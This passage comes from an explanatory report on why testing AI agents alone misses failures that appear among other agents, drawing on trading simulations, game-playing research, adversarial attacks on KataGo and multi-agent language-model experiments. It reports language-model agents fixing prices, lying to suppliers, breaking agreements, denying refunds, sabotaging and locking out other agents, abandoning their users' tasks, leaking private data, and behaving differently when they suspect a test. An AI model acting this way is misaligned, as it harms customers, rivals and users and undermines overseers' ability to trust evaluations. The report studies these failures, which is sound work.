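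A tester could easily miss the second route. When Dou and colleagues forced one trader to trade more aggressively for a single period in a noisy market, it earned more, and its rival lost money but didn't retaliate. A test that checks only for retaliation would pass both traders. Someone testing one trader alone might notice that it is too cautious, but would probably see this as a problem for its owner, since the harm to others comes from several traders sharing the error. Limiting the traders' memory might prevent retaliation, but the researchers warn that it could make the learning error worse.

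Along both routes, prices contained less information and were further from the asset's true value when there was more collusion. The market also became less liquid, so a random order of a given size moved the price more. With little noise, the two traders' profits of about 54 each came almost entirely from the third group of investors. With high noise, about 88 of their combined profit of 108 came from that group and 20 from the noise traders.

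### How far the simulations apply

These results come from simulated markets, and Dou and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. Their informed traders all know the asset's exact value, which no real fund does. The gain from collusion generally shrank as the number of traders increased, up to nine in the simulations.

Learning was also very slow. A run ended only after no trader's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took about 20 million to 50 billion periods in total. At one period a second during US trading hours, that is more than three years to over 8,000 years. Traders could hardly learn this way in a live market, but they may not need to, because hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first. It is less clear that programs trained in different firms' simulators would collude when they first met, because most of the profit gain disappeared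 when Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from separate training runs.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion", which normally means a secret agreement, when their paper says there was none. The objection matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but it has less force as a criticism of the experiment, because Dou and colleagues define collusion by its effects. Under their definition, profits must exceed the competitive level, and each trader must be able to gain in the short term, at the others' expense, by trading more aggressively. Goldstein told Rogelberg (2025), in *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, that looking for communication is the wrong way to think about collusion between algorithms.

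### What the rules require

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to test a trading algorithm before they release it or update it substantially. Firms must check that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, follows the trading venue's rules, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. They have to run most of these tests away from the live market, in their own environment or one that a venue or supplier provides. A companion regulation, 2017/584, requires venues to give their members access to test facilities. These can include a simulation that reproduces real market conditions, including disorderly ones, as closely as possible.

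The regulation doesn't specify which other traders a firm's test has to include, or whether they must learn. In the annual stress test, firms run their systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This checks whether the software can handle a busy market, but not how other traders would respond to the software. A firm could therefore meet the testing requirements using only a fixed environment.

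Other rules apply after release and don't depend on predicting how rivals will react. A firm must first deploy an algorithm within preset limits, for example on the number and value of its orders. It must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, and have a kill function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Venues must be able to halt or restrict trading when prices move sharply. These halts, called circuit breakers, respond to the combined effect of everyone's orders, which no single firm can observe in its own test. The 2014 version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues recommends using short pauses more often, with an orderly auction to restart trading.

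Central banks have started to consider traders that learn. According to Rogelberg, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that AI traders could act as a herd and make markets less resilient, and he called for a kill switch and more human oversight. In April 2025, the committee wrote in *Financial Stability in Focus* that, among other concerns, AI models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The committee did not claim to have observed this.

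Circuit breakers and kill switches are best suited to sudden failures such as the flash crash or the Knight Capital loss. They would probably do nothing about the collusion in Dou and colleagues' simulations. In the simplified example, the price rises to 106 instead of 108, and an alarm triggered by sharp price moves would not detect the difference.

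## Why do trained agents fail with partners and opponents they have not met?

The pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues lost most of their extra profit when they faced sellers from other training runs. Researchers who train agents to play games have studied the same problem since at least 2017, and game scores make it easy to measure. Most of their evidence comes from systems that can play only one game, so it helps explain what causes the problem but is a weaker guide to how often today's general-purpose agents have it.

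### Learning while everyone else learns

The simplest way to train several agents is to let each one learn by trial and error and treat the others as part of its environment. That environment changes during training because the other agents are learning too, so a move that worked earlier may fail later even though the rules of the game are the same. Many learning methods are proven to converge in a fixed environment, but those proofs do not apply here.

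In self-play, an agent trains by playing against current or older copies of itself. Its opponent is always about as strong as it is, so practice gets harder as the agent improves. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best humans at chess and Go. But an agent that trains only with itself mostly sees the situations its own habits lead to, and it can come to depend on co-players that share them.

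### Partners from another training run

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured how much agents depend on the partners they trained with. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between runs. If D is the average score of pairs that trained together and O is the average score of mixed pairs, the proportional loss is (D − O) / D. They call the effect joint policy correlation.

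In the laser tag game, an agent scores a point each time it hits the other agent twice with a beam of light. In another game, agents collect apples. The table gives the combined score of both agents.

| Game | Trained together | From separate runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Collecting apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |

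The swapped agents were as well trained as the original partners, using the same method and the same game. The apple collectors lost almost nothing, presumably because they can collect apples without coordinating. On the larger laser tag maps, agents see less of what is going on, so they probably rely more on guesses about the other player.

Lanctot and colleagues reduced the drop in score with unfamiliar partners by training each agent against a mixture of policies instead of a single partner. On the largest map, the score with training partners fell slightly, from 20.15 to 18.72, but the score with agents from other runs rose from 5.71 to 15.90. A tester who looked only at pairs that had trained together would have preferred the original method.

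### Arbitrary conventions

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to show why agents that have not met fail to coordinate even when each has learned perfectly. Two players each pull a lever without communicating, and they score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1 every time. Separately trained pairs may settle on different levers, so players from different pairs match only one time in nine and average 0.11. Two strangers could have coordinated on the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that differs from the rest. Pairs trained by self-play avoid it because it scores less in training. More training doesn't help, since each player is already doing the best it can with its training partner.

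Hu and colleagues propose other-play as a remedy. Self-play maximises J(π, π), where J(π, σ) is the score when policies π and σ play together. Other-play instead maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers, so a policy of always pulling one of them averages 0.11, while pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.9.

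The researchers also tested agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colours and numbers. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 with themselves but only 2.52 with separately trained agents of the same kind. In one case, an agent hinted a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it as a signal to play the second. Shuffling the colours during training raised the average score with separately trained partners to 15.32, and adding another training task raised it to 22.07. All of these agents scored about 24 with themselves, so a self-play test could not have distinguished the worst from the best.

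Twenty members of a board game club then played with two of the bots. They averaged 15.75 with an other-play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot from earlier research. That self-play bot had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, so its score with similarly trained agents was a poor guide to its score with people. The problem can be worse with more players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, other-play agents scored 23.98 with themselves, 17.36 with agents from other training runs, and 12.18 in games with a bot that imitates humans.

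### Cooking with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score as they make and serve onion soup. The researchers compared agents trained with other AI agents, mainly by self-play, with agents trained alongside a model that imitated recorded human players.

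Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a second human model they had not encountered in training. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and waited beside it while its partner filled the other. In another, its strategy relied on everyone walking round in the same direction, and it kept bumping into people until they gave way.

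Sixty people recruited online then played with the agents. The agents trained with the human model scored higher in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the best of the other agents in the remaining two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant after Carroll and colleagues removed games in which people mostly obstructed or tested the agent. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance. The advantage was also smaller with real people than with the simulated human, possibly because people learned to work around the agent's habits. A fixed model of a human can therefore exaggerate a failure that an adaptive partner would partly make up for.

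*OvercookedV2* (2025), a harder version of the game, tested whether agents fail with strangers only because they are in positions they have never practised. Agents trained from a wider range of situations still did far worse with strangers in most kitchens. Ordinary self-play agents averaged between 145 and 195 with their training partners, but between −81 and 40 with strangers.

Competition can hide this weakness, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent plans for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent assumes its partner will make the best move and expects 8 points, but gets 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

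### Opponents that train against a frozen policy

The competitive example assumes that an unexpected move is a mistake. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues looked for opponents whose strange moves would make a trained agent lose. They froze simulated robots that had been trained by self-play, then trained a new opponent against each one. Because the frozen robot no longer changed, training its opponent was an ordinary single-agent problem, without the difficulty of several agents adapting to each other as they learn.

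In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The normal blocker won 47% of games, while the new one won 86% after training for less than 3% as many steps as the runner. The new blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and observing this made the runner's policy choose bad movements. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the new blocker, though it did worse than before against the normal one.

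The new blocker had learned which strange positions worked. Strange behavior alone was not enough, since blockers that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of the time. The method was less effective in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses. There, the new opponents did worse than ordinary ones against two of the three wrestlers.

Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a system and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. The deployed version is then the same one that was tested, but it is also a fixed target for anyone who can practise against a copy.

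### A superhuman program that loses to a weak player

The robots were not especially capable, so a stronger system might have been safe. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and its strength depends partly on how many positions it visits before each move. The researchers could query the network but did not use its weights.

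When KataGo played without search, their first opponent tricked it into passing too early. They blocked that trick with a simple rule, then trained another opponent with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

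The opponent is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

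KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Years of games against ordinary opponents, even very good ones, had not shown how KataGo would perform against an opponent that learns to exploit it specifically.

### Repairs that stop the previous attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker eventually won none of 50 games against an updated version. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and the retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

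In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses and trained new attackers against each.

| Repaired version | Attacker's win rate | KataGo-style search per move |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 visits |
| The same version, different kind of attack | 91% | 512 visits |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 visits |
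| Trained through nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 visits |
| Built on a different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 visits |

KataGo plays at or above the level of top human players in all of these settings. In the second row, the attacker exploited a new weakness in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. The other attacks were variations on the ring.

The repairs made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the first attacker in the table won 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The attacker in the fourth row won 4% at 4,096 visits, but another attacker, from the last of the nine rounds, won 42% against the same version at 65,536 visits.

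With enough search, the version from the nine-round procedure lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. It would have passed a test that used only those attackers. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power compared with finding one, so they think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. In the nine-round procedure, however, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences.

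The result in the last row rules out KataGo's type of network as the cause of the weakness. The researchers now suspect self-play, because playing an opponent with the same strength and the same blind spots does little to correct them.

### Why a good average allows a terrible worst case

Suppose a program meets opponents of type i in a share wᵢ of its games and loses a fraction Lᵢ of those. Its average loss rate is

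A = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … ,

and no term is negative, so each type satisfies Lᵢ ≤ A / wᵢ.

If the program loses 1% of its games overall, a type of opponent that it faces in 10% of those games can beat it at most 10% of the time. A type that it faces in 0.5% of them could beat it every time. The overall loss rate puts no limit on how often a type it never met could win. Making the program stronger lowers that rate, but a sufficiently rare type of opponent can still win every game.

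An opponent that was too rare to affect the average can also become common once people learn that it wins. Since Wang and colleagues published the ring attack, other players have used it against several top Go programs.

Skill ratings can't reveal this danger either, because they are based on the assumption that a player who beats a strong opponent will usually beat a weak one. That assumption fails for KataGo, a Go program that beats an amateur but loses to an attacker the amateur can beat. Exploitability is the better measure. It is how much more an opponent can gain by playing the best response to an agent than it would get under equilibrium play. Training one attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker may exist.

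### The guarantee in zero-sum games

Go ought to be a favourable case. It has two players, and one player's gain is the other's loss, which makes it a zero-sum game. Every such game with finitely many moves has a value v, the average payoff that the first player gets when both play a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium policy π* guarantees that player at least v against anyone:

u(π*, σ) ≥ v for every opponent policy σ,

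where u is the first player's payoff. The reason is short. In equilibrium, the opponent is already playing a best response to π*, so no other policy earns the opponent more. Whatever the opponent fails to gain, the first player keeps.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with probability one third has an average payoff of zero against every opponent, including one that knows the policy. A developer can prove this without testing the policy against any opponent. If a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, the developer can use any of them, because they all guarantee the same average payoff.

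KataGo doesn't have this guarantee because its policy isn't an equilibrium. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to one, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and real training covers only a tiny fraction of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that self-play may be less robust than the methods used for poker and the board game Stratego, which are designed to approach equilibrium more directly.

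In other kinds of games, even an exact equilibrium policy offers no such protection. The proof depends on the opponent's best outcome being the first player's worst, which isn't true when interests overlap. Pulling lever 3 is part of an equilibrium worth 1 point, but it earns nothing with a partner who pulls lever 7. Driving on the right works well only where others do it too. Gleave and colleagues left games like driving out of their study because even the best policy there may be exploitable.

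A third player can break the guarantee even if all the payoffs still add up to zero. Suppose three players each call heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1 point. If all three call at random, each averages zero and nobody can gain by changing alone. But if two of them always match each other while the third still calls at random, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 point per round, while the other two each gain half a point. The two may not need to communicate to do this, since the pricing programs of Hansen and colleagues became synchronized without exchanging messages.

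Even where the guarantee holds, it limits only the system's own losses. A trading program with a guaranteed minimum profit could still harm people who are not players in the game.

### Newer and more general agents

Agents have become much better at cooperating with unfamiliar partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked leading language models to write game-playing programs that would work with independently written partners. Each model had two hours and could test its program only with copies of that program. The finished programs then played without the model's help. Across the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had average scores of 138 to 214 when paired with themselves and 137 to 211 when paired with programs from other runs. The largest drop in any kitchen was from 214 to 177.

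The models' general ability doesn't fully explain this success. The more capable models did better than weaker ones when Chirra and colleagues asked for programs that work with unfamiliar partners. When asked instead for programs that score as high as possible with copies of themselves, the more capable models produced programs with a larger performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners. An evaluator would therefore need to know what the developer optimised for, as well as how capable the model is.

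The models may also coordinate well because they learned from similar data, which could lead them to default to the same obvious choice. Cues that point to such a choice are not always reliable. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that meaningful labels helped some language-model agents but led others to choose inconsistently between competing strategies.

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents that play well together can do badly with an unfamiliar partner. Agents from separate runs of one conventional training method scored 24.43 with each other but only 4.41 with a bot that follows human players' conventions. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with the same bot, and 20.25 once the model had a written description of the conventions. More varied training can also help. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*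 (2026), agents trained with varied partners and simulated kitchens did better than agents trained by earlier methods when paired with unfamiliar agents and with models of human players.

In competitive settings, adaptive attackers remain a problem for general systems. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), language models trained against a learning attacker still failed in roughly 7% to 25% of adaptive attacks, compared with 34% to 62% for the original models. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents against an attacker that adjusts to each defence, found that restricting what an agent can do worked better than detecting malicious text.

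Chirra and colleagues tested only games in which all players share one score, so their results do not show how the same models' programs would perform with unfamiliar co-players in a market or a negotiation, where a co-player may profit from being misunderstood.

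## Do language-model agents behave differently among other agents?

The game-playing programs of Chirra and colleagues all shared one score, but language-model agents that work for different owners have different interests. Unlike the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues, they can also write to each other. Several groups have given the same models similar tasks both alone and with other agents. The results are hard to compare because a model that misbehaves among rivals may have changed its behaviour, or may have had its first opportunity to misbehave.

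### One vending machine or several

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, tests whether a model can run a small business for a simulated year. The model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds wholesalers online, orders by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

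The suppliers and customers in Vending-Bench react to the model, but they are part of the simulation and have no scores, so this is close to a single-system test. A second version, Vending-Bench Arena, adds rivals by having several models each run a machine at the same location. The models can email each other, trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, which makes it a more elaborate version of the two-seller market.

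### Price cartels

Price-fixing takes at least two sellers, so it can appear only in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception seen in other recent Claude models. It still fixed prices, but less often than they had. In one run it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, then accepted the rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that didn't keep to the agreed prices.

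Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described five Arena games between Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 started collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations and GPT-5.5 never did, so how much Opus 4.8 colluded depended partly on which other models were in the game. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

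The next model, Claude Opus 5, proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar* (Miranda, 2026) reports that the model offered rivals wholesale discounts if they kept their retail prices up, and once suggested dividing the market by product, reasoning that this would not count as an anticompetitive agreement. It also promised Moonshot's Kimi K3 that their pact would last all year, broke it after 12 days and waited another week to admit this. Across all runs it broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to join the discount scheme and repeatedly reported it to the simulated management.

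Anthropic had described the model much more favourably. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, the company announced on 25 July 2026 that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

Anthropic's finding and the Arena results don't necessarily contradict each other. As with KataGo's loss rate, a system can do well on average and still do very badly in a situation that the test rarely includes, and a test without rival sellers can't include a cartel. But the absence of rivals explains only part of the difference. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) relays two other findings from Andon Labs. Opus 5 invented competing offers when it bargained with suppliers, and it paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can do both with no rivals present, so a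 single-system test could have caught them.

By September, the models tested no longer formed cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times but decided against it each time. However, it played against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, neither of which colluded, whereas Opus 5 had played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Because a cartel needs a willing partner, the absence of cartels would not by itself show that Opus 5.5 behaves better than Opus 5. The thirty or so rejections are stronger evidence because Opus 5.5 made those decisions itself.

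### What the solo runs already showed

The same post contains the best evidence that the presence of other agents doesn't change everything about a model's behavior. Andon Labs ran each of the three new models alone six times, then ran them together in four Arena games.

| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
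| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Andon Labs concludes that the Arena results matched the solo results. GPT-6 Sol came first in both, well ahead of the others, so the solo test alone would have identified the top earner among these rivals. Second and third place swapped, but only $164 separated them in the Arena.

That is only one comparison, and with three models the same one would come first in both settings by chance a third of the time. In the July results, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 alone and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619, but GPT-5.6 Sol won in the Arena. This isn't strong evidence either, because the solo scores have margins of $2,094 and $1,338 and their order could be due to chance.

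More important for safety, the models also deceived suppliers when they ran the business alone. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda and soon afterwards told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price. Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler to match $2.45 when the wholesaler's price was $2.55, then told another supplier that it already had an offer of $2.45. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

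Could a tester use this kind of dishonesty to predict which models will fix prices? Andon Labs' findings on seven models suggest not.

| Model | Lied to suppliers | Colluded on prices in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | No |
| Opus 4.8 | No | Yes |
| Fable 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | No |
| Grok 4.7 | Yes | No |

"No" here means that Andon Labs reported no cases. All four combinations occur. Opus 4.8 fixed prices, although it would have looked like one of the safest models in a solo run. The three September models would have looked worse than Opus 4.8, but they did not fix prices. A solo run is therefore a reasonable test for lying to suppliers but a poor one for collusion.

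### Pricing with and without private messages

Anthropic's August 2026 work also included a simpler pricing experiment. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same costs, and each tried to maximise its own profit. As in the two-seller market, they competed by setting prices, which makes this a Bertrand game. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round three they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

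Anthropic then removed every way for the agents to communicate directly. The agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings, which Anthropic also describes as collusion.

Matching prices are weak evidence that the sellers coordinated. If sellers have the same costs and buyers go to the cheapest, the sellers also charge the same price in the one-shot Nash equilibrium, at or just above cost. Copies of one model might even pick the same number for no strategic reason. The price level would settle the question, but Anthropic doesn't report it for this version of the game. Anthropic's interpretation is still plausible, because the language-model sellers in Fish and colleagues' study also reached high prices without exchanging messages.

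### Three agents in one codebase

Conflict between agents can be as harmful as collusion. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model worked on one shared Python program, and each had to convert it to a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

Whichever model they were based on, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Some conflicts ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. In others, the agents realised that their instructions conflicted, apologised, cleaned up and asked a human to decide.

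How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. These differences are too large to be sampling error. Testing one agent alone on the same task would not have revealed the conflict or these differences, because there would have been no other agent to lock out.

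The 98% figure overstates how safe Mythos 5 is. Agents based on the Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The Rust agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and when it won, the losers abandoned the task their users had given them. Each Mythos 5 agent also dealt only with copies of itself, which were equally inclined to make peace. Opus 4.6 might not agree to a truce, much as the self-play agents of Hu and colleagues did well with copies of themselves but badly with unfamiliar partners.

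### Groups that decide worse than one agent

Anthropic more directly compared one agent with a group in a test of decision-making. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. In the comparison condition, one agent had all the facts and decided alone.

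Single agents chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups based on the other models in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. These groups tended to decide based on what everyone already knew, and the agents with decisive information either kept it to themselves or didn't insist on it.

The single agent had an easier task because it didn't have to get any facts from others. The groups fail at that step, so a test of one agent, which leaves it out, is misleading here. An organisation that saw a near-perfect score for one agent and then split the same decision among four would get a much worse result.

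*MAEBE* (2025), a framework for evaluating groups of language models, found a similar mismatch in moral judgement. Researchers gave single models and groups questions from the Greatest Good Benchmark, including some about instrumental harm, which means hurting some people in order to help more. They could not directly predict a group's answers from the ones its members gave alone, and peer pressure pulled members towards agreement even when a supervising agent guided the discussion. However, single models also changed their answers when the researchers reworded a question, so some of the gap between individuals and groups could come from answers that were already unstable.

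Working in a group can also make agents more capable, which matters for tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects while sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The comparison is uneven because the group produced about four times as much text and could search anywhere in the code. The two methods found a similar number of flaws for the same amount of text within the parts of the code where the separate agents had to look. But they had only 12 flaws in common, so a test of separate agents would have missed most of what the group could find.

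### Leaks that spread

Agents that handle personal data can also influence each other even when they share no task. In *Does Safety Molt?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a social network modeled on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and reply to each other. They had thousands of language-model agents interact in the simulated network's communities over a simulated month and recorded how often the agents disclosed sensitive information.

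OpenAI's models violated privacy in 19.95% of cases on CIMemories, an existing privacy test with a single exchange, and in 45.30% of cases in the simulated network. Explicit instructions to protect privacy lowered the rate in the network, but it stayed above 37.8%.

The rise from 20% to 45% doesn't isolate the effect of other agents, because the two figures come from benchmarks with different tasks, and the second benchmark involves many exchanges instead of one. A model might leak just as much in a long conversation with one person.

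An agent was eight times more likely to disclose sensitive information after it had seen another agent do so. If seeing the disclosure caused the increase, one leak can lead to more, and testing an agent alone underestimates how often it will leak in a network where leaks have already begun. But agents that see a disclosure may be in conversations that invite disclosures anyway, which could explain part of the increase.

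### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model often make the same choice in situations where people would often differ, as Anthropic found in several experiments. When 30 agents started a programming project at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Other agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does. They settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

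A failure rate measured on one agent doesn't show whether copies will fail together. Suppose 100 copies meet the same situation and each fails with probability p, which may differ between situations and averages 1%. The correlation between the failures of any two copies is

ρ = (variance of p across situations) / (0.01 × 0.99).

If every situation has a failure rate of exactly 1%, ρ is 0. On average, one of 100 copies fails, and ten or more fail together less than once in a million situations. If one situation in a hundred makes every copy fail and the rest are harmless, ρ is 1. The average is still one failure per situation, but the failures all happen together. A bank could easily cope with one faulty payment agent at a time, but not with 100 at once.

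A tester can estimate ρ without any other agents by running the system many times on each situation and measuring how much the failure rate varies between situations. A careful single-system test would therefore detect most of the ways copies resemble each other. The estimate is probably too high for deployment, because deployed copies have different instructions and histories. Anthropic expects agents in actual use to vary more than those in its experiments, though still less than people.

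Testing an agent alone would also miss problems that arise when many agents make the same choice. In one experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. A lone agent might do this without causing trouble, but with many agents doing it, one run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

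### Few runs, profit-only prompts and suspicious models

Some of these comparisons use averages from only five or six runs, which are rough because a run can go badly wrong. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the original version of the test, every model had some runs that did, for example because it misread a delivery schedule.

The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is large enough to withstand this objection. Opus 5 was in a cartel in all six of its games, and Opus 5.5 was in none in its four. If the two sets of games were alike, the chance of such a perfect split would be 1 in 210. Counting the thirty rejections as separate results would overstate the evidence, because they all come from the same four games. The evidence that Fable 5 colludes more than Opus 4.8 is weaker. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were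 equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten. Agents in supposedly separate evaluation runs have also communicated with each other, which breaks the independence that these calculations assume.

Critics can also object that the vending prompt rewards only profit, whereas a real employer would presumably also tell the agent to obey the law. This is a good reason not to read the Arena's collusion rates as forecasts for real businesses, but it doesn't explain why Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol behaved so differently in the same games. Profit also didn't require misconduct, since GPT-5.6 Sol paid far more in refunds and still won. Adding an instruction to obey the law might help less than one would hope, since agents in the study by Priyanshu and colleagues still produced many leaks after being told to protect privacy.

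The models often suspect that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". In other cases suspicion made a model more careful. Opus 4.8 turned down one collusion scheme because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks it was more worried about punishment than about ethics. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the benchmark's paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customer complaints for exam questions, and it placed only small orders. Suspicion can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of misconduct, in solo tests as well, and a tester can't correct for it without knowing the direction.

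One way around this problem is to have agents run real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents come up with their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Several of the businesses had made four sales or fewer and were losing money, so they are still too small to show how agents treat serious rivals.

### Adapting within a game

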